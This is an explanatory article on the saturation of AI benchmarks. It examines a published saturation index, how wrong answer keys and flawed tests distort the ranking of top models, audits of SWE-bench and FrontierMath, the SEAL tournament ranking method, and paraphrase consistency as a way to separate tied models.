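The panel ranged from flagship models to small, cheap ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. That range can't fully explain the correlation, because LMArena's ranking of nearly the same models agreed much less with the ranking on real changes. But LMArena's voters weren't judging forecasts, so the weaker agreement doesn't show that they chose the wrong models for conversation.

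## Saturated benchmarks and faulty answer keys

As models improve on a benchmark, the top scores tend to get closer together, so first place can change easily. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judge saturation by whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. They do not use human performance as the threshold, as some researchers do, because models can pass it and still differ clearly from one another.

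### From scores to a saturation index

Their *saturation index* compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the two scores, written as fractions, on a benchmark with *n* questions. They estimate the standard error of the gap as

SE = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ).

Dividing the gap by this error gives

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE,

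and the index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap outgrows the error. Akhtar and colleagues class a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and the fifth-ranked model scored 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and the index is exp(−0.087), or 0.92.

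The index divides by √*n* where the ordinary standard error for two independent scores divides by *n*, so it in effect treats MATH-500 as a test of 22 questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the ordinary formula would make those look unsaturated almost automatically. The table compares the published index for five benchmarks with the values the ordinary formula gives.

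| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with the ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The two versions of the index rank benchmarks by saturation in nearly the same order, but the choice of formula strongly affects how many count as saturated. Across all the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between the versions is 0.92, yet only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. Using a larger error than the ordinary one is defensible because published scores also vary with prompts and harnesses, but the amount added here is arbitrary.

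The five leading models on LiveBench were tied at about 79%, with a fifth of the test still unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and reserve the strict sense of saturation for ties near the ceiling. Stagnation may be temporary, because a better kind of model can spread the scores out again. But the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish stagnation from saturation.

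### What went with saturation in 60 benchmarks

By this measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. Most of the 60 came from the reports that companies publish with new models. Akhtar and colleagues looked for properties that the saturated benchmarks had in common.

Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but the difference is not statistically significant. In Akhtar and colleagues' regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistently associated with the index. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation, but a close fit is easy to achieve with many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

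Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index depends on the number of questions. If MATH-500 had 5,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. More questions help separate close models, but the association doesn't show that large tests are harder to saturate for any other reason.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied had private test data, which is too few to justify rejecting the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, as they do. Keeping the data private seemed to make no difference, but even if none of the four had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

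In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues stated that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. The latest abstract still lists expert curation as a factor, but the analysis is more cautious. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, remained unsaturated after long use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may explain part of the difference. They do not list curation among the consistent effects in the regression.

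Age is also the main reason multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, since the multilingual benchmarks were 16 months newer on average. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with written answers.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including contamination, ambiguous questions and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also almost two years older, so they had more time to saturate and people had more time to find their faults. Whether or not faults help cause saturation, they harm a ranking more once a benchmark is saturated.

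### Wrong keys near the ceiling

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them.

| Model | Sound questions solved, of 480 | Wrong keys matched, of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 0 | 94.0% |
| B | 461 | 15 | 95.2% |

A solves nine more sound questions than B, but B gains 15 points by matching wrong keys and so leads by six. B might match them because it memorized them, or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote them. On a multiple-choice test, even guessing would give B an advantage on these questions, because a model that picks one of four options at random matches the wrong key a quarter of the time, while a model that works out the right answer never does.

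Twenty wrong keys can't reverse a lead of more than 20 questions, or 4 points. If A solved 400 of the sound questions and B solved 300, the faulty ones couldn't change their order. But two models that both score near the ceiling can't be that far apart. A fails only 10 sound questions and B only 19, both fewer than the 20 questions with wrong keys.

The faulty key also means that a model that answered all 500 questions correctly would score only 96%, because it would disagree with the key on 20 of them. Any model that scores above 96% must have given some wrong answers that match errors in the key. Among models that answer the other 480 questions correctly, higher scores indicate worse performance, because a model can score higher only by matching more of the key's errors.

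Removing the 20 questions puts A ahead, 97.9% to 96.0%. This is the right order, but an evaluator who saw only these scores couldn't be sure of it. A fails 10 of the remaining questions and B fails 19. If they have no failures in common, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven.

### Audits and what they did to the order

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of the pictures in ImageNet's validation set had a wrong label. They found that some smaller networks did better than larger ones on the mislabelled pictures once the labels were corrected, apparently because the larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. On the whole test with corrected labels, ResNet-50 still beat the smaller ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 would overtake it if originally mislabelled pictures became 6% more common.

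Among language models, Stanford (2025) reports one case where correcting errors did change the ranking. Koyejo and Truong used statistical methods to find questions that unusually many models got wrong, a sign that the question or its marking may be faulty. One benchmark's key gave the answer as "$5", and the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After the revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

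Faults in answer extraction lower the scores only of models that habitually write answers in a form the grader rejects. The change in DeepSeek-R1's rank doesn't show how many points it gained. Questions that many models fail can be sound but hard, so a person has to check them before anyone removes them.

Recent audits of programming benchmarks are stronger evidence about scores than about rankings. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject working repairs. Akhtar and colleagues explain that some of these tests are too narrow and might accept only one way of writing the repair, while others are too wide and might check for behaviour that the task never requested.

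The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, yet Paul quotes a score of 93.9% for SWE-bench Verified. A model with that score failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. A model can pass a flawed test by luck, but it has a much better chance if it saw the original repair during training. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's software projects during training.

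Exposure differs between models, so it could plausibly have put them in the wrong order. But OpenAI stopped using the benchmark instead of repairing it and re-scoring the models, and the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. The audit shows that the scores were distorted, but not which pairs of models, if any, were ranked in the wrong order.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If no model could pass a broken task, scores would stop at about 70%. The 77.8% score that Paul quotes therefore implies that a model received credit for at least a quarter of the broken tasks. Whether this credit changed the ranking depends on which models received it, but a count of broken tasks doesn't show that. The count does show that SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness near its ceiling as SWE-bench Verified, which it succeeded.

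Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The answers are hard to guess, so when a key is wrong, models that solve the problem usually lose marks and the others gain nothing. In the extreme case, all of these errors would be wrong keys that no model could match. If they were spread evenly over easy and hard problems, models able to solve 60% and 50% of the problems would score about 35% and 29%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6, making it harder to detect.

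The errors may be concentrated in the hardest problems, which few people can check. Because only the best models solve those problems, such errors would lower the best models' scores most. Correcting the answer key can change scores considerably without changing the ranking. Checking whether the ranking changed would require scoring the same answers against both versions of the key.

### Other uses for a saturated benchmark

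Developers often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the old tasks may still reveal differences that accuracy doesn't. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. After its accuracy scores saturated, researchers used it to study shortcuts, performance on unfamiliar tasks, efficiency, reliability, the relative importance of the model and its harness, and how much an agent helps a person.

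Some shortcuts in CORE-Bench had been hard to foresee when agents were weaker, so the researchers produced an improved version, v1.1, and a separate set of unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy on v1.1 was saturated, but researchers could still use it to measure efficiency and reliability and to compare models and harnesses.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose both succeed in 95% of attempts, but one always fails the same 5% of tasks, while the other has a 5% chance of failing any task on any attempt. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 95% of the tasks and the second on 77%. A user who can identify the difficult tasks in advance may prefer the first agent, while one who can check the results and try again may prefer the second.

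In a small randomized experiment, people reproduced results about twice as fast with an agent as without one. The true speed-up is probably greater, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent reached the time limit before finishing. An experiment like this shows whether an agent is useful, but it can rank agents only if different participants use different ones.

Ranking by cost or reliability creates a new ranking rather than refining the old one. The most accurate agent may well be the most expensive. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to rank models by quality using the answers they had already given.

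For each task, a language model first sorts eight AI models' answers roughly by quality. The answers then enter a knockout tournament, arranged so that strong ones don't meet early. In each match, a language model compares two answers using fixed principles and a checklist. After every round, a language model refines the checklist to bring out differences between the remaining answers. The results for all tasks are then combined into one ranking.

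Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with the one produced by judging all 28 possible pairs of answers on every task. The table gives each method's rank correlation with that full comparison.

| Benchmark | Subject | Original scores | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | −0.57 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| BFCL-v2 | Use of software tools | 0.71 | 0.98 |

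SEAL also produced the same leader as the full comparison on all four benchmarks, while the original scores did so on none. It needed about 12 language model calls per task instead of 28, which reduced the estimated cost on HumanEval from $174 to $59.

These results show that SEAL can replace judging every pair while using less computation. They don't show that either method ranks the better model first, because both depend on a language model's preferences. When two solutions to an arithmetic problem reach the same correct number, the judge can only compare the explanations, and it may favour the longer or more polished one. The negative correlation for GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark ranks mathematically weaker models higher. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would also produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 15% of the time.

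SEAL's rankings were stable when Chen and colleagues repeated them, with an average correlation of 0.97 between runs on HumanEval, but a consistent bias in the judge would produce the same stability. Wider gaps between scores don't prove that a ranking is better either. A simpler method, in which a language model marked each answer against a fixed rubric, spread the GSM8K scores almost six times as widely as the original marking did, but its correlation with the full comparison was only 0.26.

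The checklists can still uncover real defects. One HumanEval task asks for a program that checks whether its inputs are whole numbers. SEAL's refined checklist includes a check that the program rejects 3.0, which is a whole number in value but not in the form the task requires. Benchmark maintainers could add this check to the ordinary tests so that the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

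### Paraphrases at a perfect score

Rewording the questions is another way to separate models that have reached a benchmark's maximum score. Paul proposes a measure called the Robustness Ratio and reports that, of two models that both score 100%, one is about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrasing as the other.

The importance of a fortyfold difference depends on how often the models fail. If one fails on 20% of paraphrases and the other on 0.5%, the difference matters to almost any user. If the rates are 2% and 0.05%, the ratio is the same, but both models are very reliable. The ratio is also unstable when one rate is close to zero. If the more reliable model had failed once in 2,000 paraphrases, a second failure would cut the ratio from 40 to 20.

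In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect smaller differences at the ceiling. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six classification datasets. Each example appeared in 24 versions, varying in wording, worked examples, output randomness or the amount of noise in the text. An answer counted as consistent only if it stayed the same in all 24. Across the models and datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

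All nine models classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy, and their answers were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If the errors had been random, consistency would have been only 33% to 54%. The errors therefore occur mostly on a small group of difficult reviews, and the models classify the rest correctly however the reviews are presented.

Particular models can still differ greatly despite this general trend. The correlation is probably strong partly because difficulty varied so widely, from film reviews to GPQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, that 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so consistency distinguished the two models even though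 their accuracy was nearly the same.

The smaller model gave inconsistent answers 44% of the time, twice the larger model's 22%. On IMDB, the least consistent model gave about three times as many inconsistent answers as the most consistent. These figures suggest that a fortyfold difference is exceptional, but they don't contradict it, because Paul's measure may count failures differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only classification and no closed models, and their measure counts a model as consistent even if it repeats the same wrong answer 24 times. Even so, their results support using paraphrases to compare leading models whose accuracy is tied.

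### Mastery and optimization

Two benchmarks can have the same saturation index for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a buyer can treat the leading models as equals. In saturation by *mastery*, the best models score alike because they all have the ability being tested. The ranking no longer distinguishes them, but a buyer who needs only that ability can choose the cheapest. In saturation by *optimization*, the models still differ in ability, but training for the benchmark has raised their scores to the same level. A buyer who treats them as equals may choose a much worse model.

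New questions of the same kind can show whether models with near-perfect scores have mastered the material or differ in ways the old test missed. Suppose five models score between 98% and 99%. If they score between 97% and 98% on new questions of equal difficulty, mastery is the better explanation. If their new scores range from 78% to 97%, the old test missed large differences between them. GSM1k, the retest of GSM8K with newly written problems, showed both patterns in different model families.

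Paraphrases are a weaker check for this purpose because, although a model that has memorized the original wording may fail on them, one that has practised thousands of similar questions will probably pass. Giving all the models equal practice before the test removes that advantage. If they still tie on questions that are new to all of them, they are equally good, at least once trained for the task.

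Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimization against a fixed test compresses the scores on older benchmarks, though they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Models' mastery of the tests would explain the pattern just as well, because researchers wrote the older ones to challenge weaker models. If optimization were the main cause, popular benchmarks should also be more saturated than obscure ones of the same age. But after adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant association between saturation and either citations or appearances in companies' reports. With 60 benchmarks, they could have missed a moderate effect.

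A model that saw a problem in training may also be able to solve it without help, so the evidence of contamination in MATH-500 doesn't settle whether high scores on it reflect ability. A score can reflect both ability and optimization for the benchmark. Models may reach 95% because they can do the task, but their close scores then give developers a stronger incentive to overtake one another. The remaining points may come largely from questions with faulty answer keys or from answering in ways that suit the scoring program. If so, the order of the top models depends on points that don't reflect ability, even though most of each score does.
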